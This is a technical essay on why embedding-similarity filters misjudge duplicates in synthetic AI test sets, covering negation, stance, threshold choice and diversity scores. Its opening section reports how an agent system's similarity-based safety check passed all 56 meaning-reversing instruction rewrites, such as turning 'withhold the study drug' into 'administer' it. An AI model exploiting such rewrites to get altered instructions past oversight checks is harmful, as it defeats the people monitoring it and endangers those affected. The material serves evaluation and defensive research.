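*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested changes of this kind on a safety check in a working agent system. The check compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" from anyone reporting chest tightness to "administer the study drug", and its similarity to the original was 0.9608. All 56 scored at least 0.832, so a deduplication filter using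 the same encoder and a threshold of 0.80 would merge each with its original.

A different threshold would not have rescued the check. Frias also measured how well the scores separated the altered rewrites from 15 faithful ones, using AUROC. Here this is the chance that a random altered rewrite is less similar to its original than a random faithful one is, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfectly reversed. The two sets of rewrites gave these results:

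| Change | AUROC, first set | AUROC, separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first set, every instruction with a weakened obligation was closer to its original than any faithful rewrite was. Negation was near chance, so it was not the worst case, despite its reputation. Each row is based on few examples, however, because the 56 altered rewrites are split among several kinds of change and the two sets contain only 5 and 10 faithful rewrites.

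The remaining false merges are pairs of items that take opposite stances on the same topic. In a test for political bias, one user might ask for help with an essay supporting the death penalty, and another for help with an essay opposing it. The developer needs both items, because bias would appear as a difference in the quality of the help.

In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) compared similarity scores for pairs of arguments that agreed with scores for pairs that opposed each other. The arguments came from Kialo, a website where users debate controversial claims. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, the two distributions of scores were almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.004 (0 would mean no difference). NV-Embed-v1, a far larger encoder that led a public ranking at the time, also distinguished poorly between the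 two kinds of pairs.

People on Kialo write their own arguments instead of editing their opponents', so pairs that agree share about as much wording as pairs that disagree, and the similarity score contains almost no information about stance. When one text is an edited copy of the other, the score can be higher for an opposite claim than for a restatement. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which all-mpnet-base-v2 scores the similarity of "Global warming is real" at 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Any threshold low enough to remove the restatement also removes the opposite claim.

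### Missed duplicates

Full rewording is the simplest way to get a duplicate past the filter. One item might describe a colleague who wants an invoice backdated so that a sale counts towards last quarter. Another might describe someone in sales who would like an earlier date on a bill, to meet a target whose deadline has passed. Both test whether the assistant will help a co-worker falsify accounts, but they share very few words.

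Frias compared faithful restatements in new words with reversals that kept most of the original wording. Lexical overlap with the original text was about 6% for the restatements and about 72% for the reversals. In all 180 comparisons (20 original texts, each tested with nine encoder configurations), the restatement moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal did.

Less drastic rewording can cause the same error. Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, tested about a hundred publicly available models on a benchmark that combines negation and antonyms. Replacing a negated word with its antonym can preserve a sentence's meaning, as when "I am not guilty" becomes "I am innocent". Embeddings often don't reflect this equivalence.

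A generator can also satisfy a request for variety by changing the names or the setting. For example, one item might have a nurse ask the assistant whether to report a colleague for stealing painkillers, and another might have a warehouse worker ask the same about a colleague stealing phones. If the test is about advice on reporting theft, the second item adds little.

Changing a single name has a modest effect on similarity. On the scale that Anschütz and colleagues used, a replaced name scored 0.12, nearly the same as a negation at 0.14. A developer usually wants a filter to remove the renamed copy and keep the negated one, but no threshold can do that reliably if both edits lower the similarity by about the same amount. In a test of factual knowledge, though, changing the name may produce a distinct question, such as one about the capital of Austria instead of Australia.

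A new setting usually moves the embedding further than a new name does, since it replaces many nouns and verbs, which encoders rely on most. *The Sound of Absence* gives a rough idea of the difference: in WAVE-7B, naming a different sound moved the embedding about eight times as far as negating the original one. A filter is therefore more likely to miss the warehouse version of the theft item than a copy that only renames the nurse.

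### Separating wording from meaning

In ordinary writing, reversing a sentence's meaning usually changes only a word or two, while paraphrasing it changes most of the words. Comparing the two therefore cannot show whether an encoder ignores meaning or just responds more strongly to wording. The biomedical result above has the same weakness, because negated sentences are usually near-copies of the original, unlike most sentences with a similar meaning.

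Frias separated the two factors with a 2×2 design. Each original text has four variants, which either keep or reverse its decision and have either high or low lexical overlap with it. These invented variants of "Keep the server running during the upgrade" illustrate the design:

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Keep the server on during the upgrade. | Don't shut the machine down while new software installs. |
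| Opposite decision | Keep the server off during the upgrade. | Shut the machine down before new software installs. |

Frias used two tasks, each with ten original texts and therefore ten pairs per cell, for 80 pairs in total. One concerns whether two hypotheses are distinct, which is quite close to deduplicating test items. The other concerns whether a rewritten instruction preserves a constraint. Frias ran both on nine configurations of seven encoders, giving 18 results for each comparison.

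PAWS, a 2019 dataset by Zhang, Baldridge and He, showed that models misclassify sentence pairs with high word overlap as paraphrases until they are trained on such pairs. But it has no paraphrases with low overlap, so it doesn't cover all four combinations of high or low overlap and same or different meaning.

A naive comparison uses only two of the cells, the reversals with high overlap and the restatements with low overlap. Here, AUROC is the chance that a restatement scores higher than a reversal. It was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 results and at most 0.040 in the others. Ten restatements and ten reversals form 100 combinations, so even the best configuration ranked only about four correctly.

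The balanced comparison uses all four cells but compares each pair only with pairs of similar overlap. On this measure, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815, with a median of 0.740 on the hypotheses and 0.728 on the constraints. The configuration used in the audited agent system was near chance on both, at 0.535 and 0.440.

All nine configurations were far better at detecting wording. With the decision held constant, their AUROC for separating high overlap from low overlap was between 0.975 and 1.000. These scores were high partly because Frias made the difference in overlap very wide. When the comparison used the much smaller differences within each overlap group, AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

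Embeddings do reflect negation to some extent. Frias compared outright reversals with paraphrases when both had about 72% overlap with the original. The two strongest encoders, BGE and mxbai, separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 across the two tasks. Over the whole set, reversing a decision moved the embedding further than preserving it did in 29 of 36 comparisons at similar overlap. Frias first took the 180 comparisons with restatements as evidence that a reversal barely changes the embedding, but withdrew that claim after recognising that those comparisons did not control for overlap.

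Two other results support this correction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that all-mpnet-base-v2, which did not separate agreement from opposition on Kialo, clearly separated contradictions from entailments in an older dataset of sentence pairs. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text encoders of models that match images with captions. It subtracted the embedding of each concept from the embedding of "not" plus that concept. The differences pointed in broadly the same direction across concepts, with a mean cosine of 0.62, so these encoders represent negation fairly consistently.

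But the difference was small, at 31% of the length of an embedding. If two embeddings both have length 1 and differ by 0.31, their cosine similarity is

1 − 0.31²/2 = 0.95

A filter with a threshold of 0.90 would still merge the pair, even though the embedding reflects the "not". The same applies to BGE and mxbai. A high AUROC at matched overlap means that they usually give a paraphrase a higher similarity score than a reversal, but both scores could still be above the threshold.

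The balanced comparison is the better test of what an encoder can represent, but the naive one may better predict what happens in a real test set. A generated set would resemble the two cells of the naive comparison if it mixed near-copies that differ in one critical detail with reworded repeats. The actual mix will vary by generator, and no one seems to have measured it.

The study is also small. With ten pairs per cell, most of the separate results for high or low overlap could be due to chance. One annotator labelled the pairs, one language model wrote them, and Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The texts are short software and clinical instructions. In a longer scenario, a single changed word is a smaller share of the text and would probably affect the embedding even less, which would make false merges more common.

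### Why one threshold does not suit both kinds of pair

Even a good encoder may need different thresholds for near-copies and reworded pairs. Frias found that the best thresholds for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. For a typical encoder, the best values might be 0.95 for near-copies and 0.69 for reworded pairs. Using 0.95 for everything would miss most of the reworded duplicates, while using 0.69 would merge nearly all the near-copies.

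Frias also tested five thresholds (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) taken from existing software and vendors' recommendations. Across nine configurations and two tasks, this gave 90 balanced accuracy scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on same-decision pairs and on opposite-decision pairs, and guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525. The two lowest thresholds probably pull the median down, because nearly any two texts on one topic have a similarity above them, and treating every pair as a match gives exactly 0.5. A developer who calibrated the threshold could expect to do somewhat better than the median.

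The value of 0.95 is the default for a deduplication filter in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. In 20% to 90% of cases in Frias's tests, depending on the encoder, the filter removed a document that disagreed with the one it kept. LangChain's tests for the filter, like those for the other three components in the audit, included no pair of texts with the same wording but different decisions, which may explain why the fault went unnoticed.

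When Frias dropped the threshold and matched texts with their closest neighbours instead, 20% to 40% of the matches were still wrong.

### Encoders trained on negation and stance

Developers can make an encoder more sensitive to negation by training it on negated sentences as hard negatives. Anschütz and colleagues did this with all-mpnet-base-v2, using tens of thousands of sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and a negated version. On their scale, the effect of a negation on similarity rose from 0.14 to 0.65. The effect of an antonym rose from 0.07 to 0.24, although most of the training examples were simple negated verbs. The effect of a changed number rose only from 0.01 to 0.02.

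The effect of replacing a name fell from 0.12 to 0.04, which should help a filter catch items that differ only in names. But the encoder's score on detecting duplicate questions fell from 90.15 to 77.69 out of 100. That task is very similar to deduplicating test items, so this loss could easily outweigh the gain on negation.

Truong and colleagues trained the same encoder on a wider range of negations, which they generated with GPT-3.5, including words such as "never", prefixes such as "un-", and antonyms. They tested it on NevIR, a benchmark with two contrasting queries and two documents in each example. An encoder passes an example only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, which happens 25% of the time by chance. The original encoder passed 8.1% of the examples, probably because it tended to rank the same document first for both queries. The trained version passed 40.6%.

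Training also corrected the global warming example. The similarity of "Global warming is real" to the claim that it is a hoax fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the similarity to the emphatic restatement rose from 0.78 to 0.85. A threshold of 0.80 would now classify both pairs correctly. On general benchmarks, the average score fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but the clustering score fell from 43.7 to 36.9 and the retrieval score from 43.1 to 35.8.

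However, this training may worsen the error with weakened obligations. Truong and colleagues also generated hedged sentences, such as "I will probably go to school", using words that included "should" and "might". They trained the encoder to place these sentences close to the unhedged originals. This makes sense if the aim is to show that a hedged claim is closer to the original than a negated one is, but a filter for test items may need "must" and "should" to be further apart. Frias suggests building on these encoders and describes weakened obligations as a form of hedging, but doesn't mention that the training pulls hedged sentences closer to the originals. Neither Truong and colleagues nor Frias tested a negation-trained encoder on obligations.

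Stance training involves a similar compromise. Ghafouri and colleagues fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2 on Kialo arguments and tested it on debates that it had not seen:

| Encoder | Divergence between agreeing and opposing pairs | Correlation with human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.004 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned with a small set of added parameters | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned throughout | 0.71 | 0.63 |

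The lighter method therefore gained most of the sensitivity to stance while losing little of its ability to measure general similarity. The researchers also searched tweets by members of the US Congress for texts similar to "Abortion is healthcare". With the original encoder, the closest matches included tweets stating that abortion is not healthcare. They used the share of matches written by Democrats as a proxy for the share that agreed with the query, and fine-tuning raised it from 76% to 91%.

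These tests used single arguments and tweets. In the notes published with the encoder, Ghafouri and colleagues warn that it may have trouble with subtle differences in stance and with texts that contain several arguments. A scenario several paragraphs long could easily involve both. Stance training might also make an encoder less sensitive to topic, and the filter could then merge items that take the same side on different subjects.

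### Repairs without retraining

A developer can reweight the dimensions of the embeddings, without changing the encoder, so that negation has more influence on the score. Blair and colleagues' linear map did much the same for stance. The right weights depend on the task, because an embedding that emphasises negation may be worse at grouping texts by topic.

Frias tried three other repairs on the agent system's safety check. One replaced its encoder with mxbai, which had done well in the balanced comparison. Another used a formula that combined cosine similarity with lexical overlap. The third replaced the embeddings with a natural language inference model, which reads two texts together and judges whether one contradicts the other. Frias then scored all three on the two sets of rewrites described earlier. The measures differ between repairs, but 0.5 is chance for all of them:

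| Repair | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Better encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine combined with lexical overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Natural language inference model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The combined formula had seemed the most promising, and Frias had predicted that it would succeed on the separately written set. It probably failed there because the faithful rewrites were worded differently from those in the first set. In the first set, the faithful rewrites had an average overlap of 0.33 with the originals, compared with about 0.65 for the altered rewrites, so high overlap was a useful sign of a changed meaning. In the separately written set, the overlap of the faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so high overlap was no longer a reliable sign.

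A developer who tested a filter only on pairs from one generator could make the same mistake, because a different generator, or even a new prompt, might change how wording relates to meaning. Frias therefore recommends testing any repair on text from a separate source. In this study, that source was only a new session with a language model that had not seen the earlier texts, so text from a human writer might change that relation more.

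Larger language models may be better at comparing two texts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was given each NevIR query together with both documents and passed 74% of the examples with no extra training, compared with 40.6% for the encoder that Truong and colleagues trained on negation. But comparing every pair this way is slow. A set of 2,000 items contains almost two million pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that even a small model would need 4.5 hours to compare all the pairs among 1,000 sentences.

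Having the language model check only the pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds the threshold would take less compute. This could prevent many false merges, since the model could detect a "not" or a changed dose before the filter discarded an item. It would not catch missed duplicates, such as the reworded invoice item or the theft in the warehouse, because those pairs fall below the threshold and would never be sent to the model.

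## Where should the similarity threshold be set?

Published thresholds mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.92, and developers rarely report how many of the pairs above them are real duplicates. The right threshold depends on the encoder, the type of item and how serious each kind of error is, so no single value could suit every set. To choose one, a developer has to measure how often pairs at each level of similarity are duplicates.

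### Published thresholds

Some developers give only a brief reason for their threshold. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up a set of short factual questions that people had written for OpenAI. It used a threshold of 0.77 with Gemini embeddings because that value "works well". *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) generates new versions of school maths problems. To keep every version distinct, it discards any whose similarity to the original or to a version already kept is above 0.85. It computes the cosine from word counts, so this threshold isn't comparable to 0.85 with an encoder.

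Other papers fit the threshold to data. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for repeated steps in models' reasoning. It tried 21 thresholds and chose 0.85, then ranked the models by how repetitive their reasoning seemed to a reader. Those rankings agreed best with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.85. *CREDENCE* (2026), which checks lists of factual claims for redundancy, uses 0.92 after validation tests. At 0.80, it could count "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927" as duplicates. *A Geometric Profile of Semantic Information in Text* (2026) recommends 0.70 for ordinary prose, because distinct sentences in book chapters almost never reach 0.90. *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025) studies semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one.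 It chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates with the share of duplicates caught.

| Source | Texts compared | Similarity computed from | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Geometric Profile of Semantic Information in Text* | Sentences of prose | Embeddings | 0.70 | Compromise between the best values for different passages |
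| Haas and colleagues | Factual questions | Gemini embeddings | 0.77 | "Works well" |
| *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* | User questions | Combined embeddings | 0.80 | Best F1 on labelled pairs |
| Singh and colleagues | Maths problems | Word counts | 0.85 | To keep the versions distinct |
| *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* | Reasoning steps | MiniLM embeddings | 0.85 | Bend in a curve, then a check against readers' rankings |
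| *CREDENCE* | Factual claims | BGE-large embeddings | 0.92 | Validation tests |

YourBench's 0.9 also falls within this range, but thresholds for different encoders are not comparable. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) uses a threshold of only 0.55 with a MiniLM encoder, because that was about the median similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour. With the gte-base encoder, random pairs of queries averaged between 0.69 and 0.76, so a threshold of 0.55 would have matched nearly every pair. The paper therefore uses 0.85 for gte-base, again the median nearest-neighbour similarity. The two thresholds are about equally strict, but the paper points out that this does not establish that matched queries can share an answer.

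The right threshold also depends on the type of text. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) reports that, at a threshold of 0.80, the cache's error rate was 11.4% on chatbot prompts from LMArena and 34.3% on search queries, which are short and full of keywords. At 0.97, the error rate was about 5% on both, but the cache could reuse an answer for only 28.1% of the search queries, compared with 72.8% of the prompts. A cache error is much like a false merge, since the system treats two questions as one when they need different answers. Short factual items may therefore need a higher threshold than longer ones.

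The threshold also depends on what the developer means by a duplicate. The set that Haas and colleagues cleaned contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Each has its own answer, and a model could get one right and another wrong, so they are not strictly duplicates. But they made up 2.7% of a general knowledge test, so removing most of them is still sensible.

The embedding filter removed 224 of 3,095 questions. A second filter based on word counts, with a manual review of each match, removed another 207. These included same-template questions about Indian vehicle registration codes and *South Park* episodes, so the threshold of 0.77 had missed many closely related questions. Neither step had much effect on the average result. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.3 before the two filters and 54.4 after.

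### Thresholds derived from a dataset

Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025), in *Eye of Judgement*, used human-written items to decide how much similarity is normal. They built POLLUX, a Russian-language benchmark of 2,100 prompts, all written by experts. The filter did not touch those prompts. It cleaned a separate collection of 78,000 model-written instructions, intended for training the models that grade answers on the benchmark. Within each type of task, it works as follows:

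1. Remove instructions with a cosine similarity above 0.8.
2. Remove instructions with a chrF score above 0.8, and treat those below 0.3 as original. (chrF measures how many short strings of characters two texts share.)
3. Find the 95th percentile of each score among pairs of expert-written instructions for the same type of task.
4. If an instruction exceeds either percentile, ask an LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare texts) whether it is a duplicate, and delete it if so.

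The human-written reference is a good idea because it adjusts for the wording that a type of task normally requires. But the percentile is calculated from pairs, while the filter is applied to single instructions. By definition, 5% of the expert-written pairs exceed the percentile. If the model-written pairs were distributed in the same way, an instruction compared with 2,000 others would exceed it about 100 times. Nearly every instruction would then go to the judge unless its low chrF score exempted it. The exemption would probably also keep fully reworded duplicates from reaching the judge, because they share few strings of characters with the originals.

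After this filter and another for non-Russian text, 26,000 instructions remained. Martynov and colleagues report that the mean pairwise cosine distance fell from 0.380 to 0.349, which suggests that diversity decreased, although they conclude that it increased significantly. The expert-written prompts had a mean of 0.374. Removing duplicates alone would normally raise the mean slightly. The language filter may explain the fall, if the instructions it removed were far from the rest.

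*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the threshold from the dataset being filtered. SMART Filtering removes easy, leaked and similar questions from multiple-choice benchmarks. To find similar ones, it embeds each question with its answer options, plots the distribution of cosine distances between questions, and uses the first peak as the threshold. It then groups pairs closer than this into clusters and deletes a random half of each.

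This step filtered out 12.57% of ARC, a set of school science questions, and 8.90% of CommonsenseQA. For MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the paper reports 3.31% in one place and 4.56% in another. People wrote all three benchmarks, so these percentages are weak evidence of how much a language model would repeat itself.

The rule adapts to the encoder and the dataset, but it is not directly related to duplication. A peak marks a common distance, and pairs just beyond it are nearly as numerous and similar as pairs just inside it. Deleting half of each cluster is also a poor compromise, because it leaves six copies of a question that appears twelve times and still deletes one of two distinct questions that the method wrongly paired.

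Gupta and colleagues checked 100 of the removed questions by hand and judged 93 similar, 5 borderline and 2 not similar. This suggests that the filter usually picks pairs that are similar, but similar questions can still test different things. Checking removed questions also cannot find duplicates that the filter missed.

### How often are similar pairs duplicates?

The best evidence comes from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, which searched the training data of Olmo 3 for tasks equivalent to problems in two coding benchmarks, MBPP (short Python exercises) and CodeForces (competition problems). The researchers embedded the problems and the training data, selected the 0.1% of training texts most similar to each problem, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether up to 100 of these from each training dataset were duplicates. A pair counted as a duplicate if learning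 to solve the training task would be enough to solve the benchmark problem.

Across 128,408 pairs, the duplicate rate was below 1% at similarities under about 0.35, rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. The estimates above 0.8 are less certain because few pairs were that similar. The paper suggests a threshold of 0.5 to 0.6, where the duplicate rate rises steeply.

The judge was fairly reliable on 190 pairs labelled by hand, recognising at least 96% of those that posed the same task and wrongly accepting at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It was less reliable when the benchmark problem was a special case of the training task, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP.

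In 63.2% of the CodeForces duplicates and 42.9% of the MBPP duplicates, the duplicate and the original described different problems that the same algorithm would solve. Only 9.9% and 19.3% were ordinary paraphrases. Most CodeForces duplicates were therefore more like the theft scenario moved from a hospital to a warehouse than like a reworded question. The nearest neighbour was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, compared with about 90% of MBPP problems, so a filter that checked only the closest match would miss many CodeForces duplicates.

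Cosine similarity usually detected duplicates better than word overlap did, at least for duplicates that language models had written, but its performance depended on the encoder. UniXcoder, an encoder for computer code, found only 0.20% of the confirmed MBPP duplicates at a threshold of 0.8.

A further experiment tested whether near neighbours that were not duplicates had a similar effect on a model. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on different kinds of text and measured its accuracy on problems whose duplicates it had not seen:

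| Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Reworded or altered duplicates of other problems | Near neighbours that were not duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0% | 86.0% to 87.9% | 65.3% to 68.6% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 53.6% | 48.8% |

The near neighbours brought no clear gain on either benchmark, and they lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, from 36.9% to 22.9%. Closeness in embedding space was therefore not enough on its own for one task to help with another. The MuSR result is weaker evidence than it looks, because even the nearest training texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, so a similarity filter would have kept all of them.

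These results carry over only partly to synthetic test sets. The study matched training data to code benchmarks, where two tasks are equivalent if the same program solves both. It is harder to decide whether two scenarios test the same kind of dishonesty. Items from a single generator also tend to share a template and a topic, which raises the similarity of pairs that are not duplicates.

The curve also depends on how common duplicates are. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a pair with similarity s is a duplicate are

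odds(duplicate | s) = odds(duplicate) × P(s | duplicate) / P(s | not duplicate)

Suppose one pair in 1,000 is a duplicate, and half the pairs with a similarity of 0.80 are duplicates. In a more repetitive set, where one pair in 100 is a duplicate, the odds that a pair at 0.80 is a duplicate are about ten times as high, so 91% of those pairs would be duplicates. A threshold that works for one generator could therefore be too strict or too loose for another, even with the same encoder and the same type of item.

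### The base-rate problem

In most test sets, duplicate pairs are very rare compared with other pairs. A set of 1,000 items has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Suppose that 500 of them are true duplicates, and that a filter catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging only 0.5% of the rest:

| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 500 | 400 |
| Not duplicates | 499,000 | 2,495 |
| Total | 499,500 | 2,895 |

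Only 400 of the 2,895 flags are correct, a precision of about 14%. To reach 80% precision with the same 400 correct flags, the filter could make at most 100 wrong ones, or one per 4,990 non-duplicate pairs.

Developers can easily miss this problem if they tune a threshold on a balanced sample. *MeanCache* (2024), for example, used equal numbers of duplicate and non-duplicate queries and found a best threshold of 0.78 for one encoder. On a balanced sample, the filter in the table above would have a precision of 99.4%.

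A better classifier would not remove the problem. Soft Contamination reports a language model trained to recognise MBPP duplicates, which reached a precision of 97.7% on a sample in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates. It caught 89.3% of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the other pairs. At the same error rates, its precision on the set of 1,000 items would be only 11%. In practice its precision would probably be much higher, because it was trained and tested on close neighbours, and most pairs in a test set are easier to tell apart.

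The number of wrong flags also differs from the number of items lost. If nearly all 2,495 wrong flags fell among 71 items that closely resembled one another, the filter would keep one and lose 70. If the same number of flags were scattered at random, the filter would lose far more items.

### Set size, order and chains

**Set size.** A fixed threshold removes a larger share of items as a set grows, because the filter compares each new item with more of the others. Suppose that all n items are distinct, and that the greedy filter wrongly flags any given pair with probability p. Once it has kept k items, the next one survives with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The filter therefore keeps about ln(1 + pn)/p items in total. With p = 0.005, this gives:

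| Items generated | Items kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 358 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 786 | 92% |

Real errors are not scattered at random, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Some of the increase would also be justified in a real set, since a generator with few ideas repeats itself more in a longer run. But a developer who tunes a threshold on a pilot of 200 items may lose far more items than expected on a set of 20,000. Comparing items only within a chapter (Islam and colleagues) or a type of task (Martynov and colleagues) limits this growth.

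The order in which a greedy filter processes the items can matter even more than in the earlier three-item example. Suppose a sycophancy test includes one general item, in which a user wants agreement with a false health claim, and ten specific ones about vaccines, fluoride, homeopathy and so on. Each specific item has a similarity of 0.91 to the general one. If they differ from it in unrelated directions, their similarity to one another is 0.91², or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.90, a filter that starts with the general item discards all ten specific ones. If the general item comes last, the filter discards only that item.

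A developer can choose the order deliberately. When Haas and colleagues found a group of similar questions, they preferred to keep one that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. This makes the choice less arbitrary but the final set harder than the original. A developer with no such preference can at least run the filter on several random orders to see how much the result varies.

**Chains.** The chains that clustering can form, described earlier, may join items that test quite different things. Consider three requests to an assistant:

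- A: a tenant wants help with a letter to the landlord about a leak.
- B: a tenant wants help with a letter that exaggerates the damage from a leak.
- C: a tenant wants help with a letter that invents an injury from a leak.

Item A tests ordinary helpfulness, while C tests whether the assistant will help with fraud. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.91, as do B and C. Each pair is then about 24.5° apart, so A and C could be as much as 49° apart, with a similarity of only 0.66. A method that joins every linked pair would still put all three in one cluster. If two more items continued the chain in the same direction at the same spacing, its ends would be 98° apart and have a negative similarity.

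One remedy is complete-linkage clustering, which joins two groups only if every pair across them exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, it would never put A and C in the same cluster, but it could still put B with either, so a developer would need to check which pairing made more sense.

### A calibration procedure

A developer can choose a threshold from labelled pairs as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a duplicate for this test, with examples.
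2. Compute the similarity of every pair and divide the range into bands.
3. Label a random sample of pairs from each band, without showing the labellers the similarity scores.
4. Plot the share of duplicates in each band, and multiply it by the number of pairs in the band to estimate the total.
5. Decide how costly a false merge is compared with a missed duplicate.
6. Set the threshold where merging starts to do more good than harm.
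7. Repeat the procedure for each encoder and each type of item.

If a false merge costs F and a missed duplicate costs M, merging a pair is worthwhile when the chance that it is a duplicate exceeds F/(F + M). These invented results for a set of 1,000 items show how the calculation works:

| Similarity | Pairs | Duplicates among 50 labelled pairs | Estimated duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and above | 200 | 45 | 180 |
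| 0.80 to 0.90 | 400 | 20 | 160 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 2,000 | 3 | 120 |
| Below 0.70 | 496,900 | 0 | Unknown |

If a missed duplicate and a false merge are equally bad, a band is worth flagging only if more than 50% of its pairs are duplicates, so the threshold should be 0.90. The filter would then flag about 180 duplicates and 20 other pairs. If a missed duplicate is twice as bad as a false merge, the duplicate rate only has to exceed 33%. A threshold of 0.80 then seems better, and would flag about 340 duplicates and 260 other pairs. But the 40% estimate for the second band comes from only 50 labels and has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the developer should label more pairs before relying on it. If a false merge is ten times as bad as a missed duplicate, perhaps because the set has few items for each failure, the rate must exceed 91%, and the filter should remove nothing automatically.

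Instead of using a single threshold, the developer could have a person or an LLM judge review all 2,600 pairs above 0.70, about 0.5% of the total. *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era* (2025) similarly advises expert review of AI-written exam questions for pairs between 0.80 and 0.89, and allows pairs between 0.50 and 0.64 as long as they do not appear in the same test booklet. Those bands come from earlier work, so a developer would still need to check them against their own items.

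Existing human ratings are a poor substitute for new labels. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared MiniLM similarities for general sentence pairs with people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how similar the sentences were in meaning. Pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.6 had a median rating of 0.42, and pairs between 0.6 and 0.7 had a median of 0.60. The method is sound, but ratings of similarity in meaning do not show whether two items test the same thing.

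A developer who changes encoders can start from the threshold that flags the same share of pairs as before, but should then label a new sample of pairs. Plotting near-copies and reworded pairs separately also helps, because Frias found that no single threshold suited both.

In the lowest band, finding no duplicates among 50 pairs is compatible with a duplicate rate of up to about 6%, or almost 30,000 pairs in this example. The true number is probably far smaller, but estimating it by labelling random pairs would take too many labels. A developer can instead have a person, or a model other than the generator, completely reword 100 of the items, then count how many of the reworded copies the filter catches as duplicates.

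## Does greater spread in embedding space mean more distinct concepts?

Greater spread usually means more distinct concepts when one set repeats a single idea and the other does not, but it is a poor guide to which set has more concepts when both contain several. This matters because many developers report a single number for the whole set, such as the mean pairwise cosine distance, as evidence that it is diverse.

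Mean pairwise distance can mislead even when the embeddings are accurate. Suppose a sycophancy test consists of 50 copies of one question about vaccines and 50 copies of one question about the moon landings, and the two questions have a cosine distance of 0.9. The mean distance over all pairs is about 0.45. Another test with 100 different questions about vaccines has a mean distance of 0.30, so it scores lower even though it has 50 times as many distinct questions.

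Real test sets are rarely so repetitive. Most of the evidence on how embedding scores perform in less extreme cases comes from sets of replies, sentences and mathematical solutions.

### One idea or five

To check a diversity score, researchers need sets of texts that differ in diversity by design. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had crowd workers write them. Each worker read a prompt, wrote five responses with content as different as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. Both sets varied in wording, but only the first varied in content. For example, if someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes of a film, the first set might include "everything" and "why do you care?", while the second might contain five ways of saying "not much".

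Tevet and Berant collected 200 sets for each of three tasks: ending a short story, replying to an online comment and continuing a three-word prompt. They measured how accurately they could identify the sets with varied content using each score at its best cut-off. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Score | Story endings | Replies | Prompt continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of word sequences that are unique | 77% | 67% | 68% |
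| Average cosine similarity (Sentence-BERT) | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Average of ten human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings outperform word counts on every task, and people outperform embeddings, though by only two points on replies. A single reviewer would probably do worse than the average of ten reviewers.

People also find diversity hard to judge. In pilot studies, raters gave varied sets low diversity ratings when the quality was poor, and they struggled to judge more than ten responses at a time. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) says that human judgements of diversity are costly and feasible only for small sets. The human evidence therefore covers only a few short texts at a time, whereas a synthetic test set may contain thousands of items.

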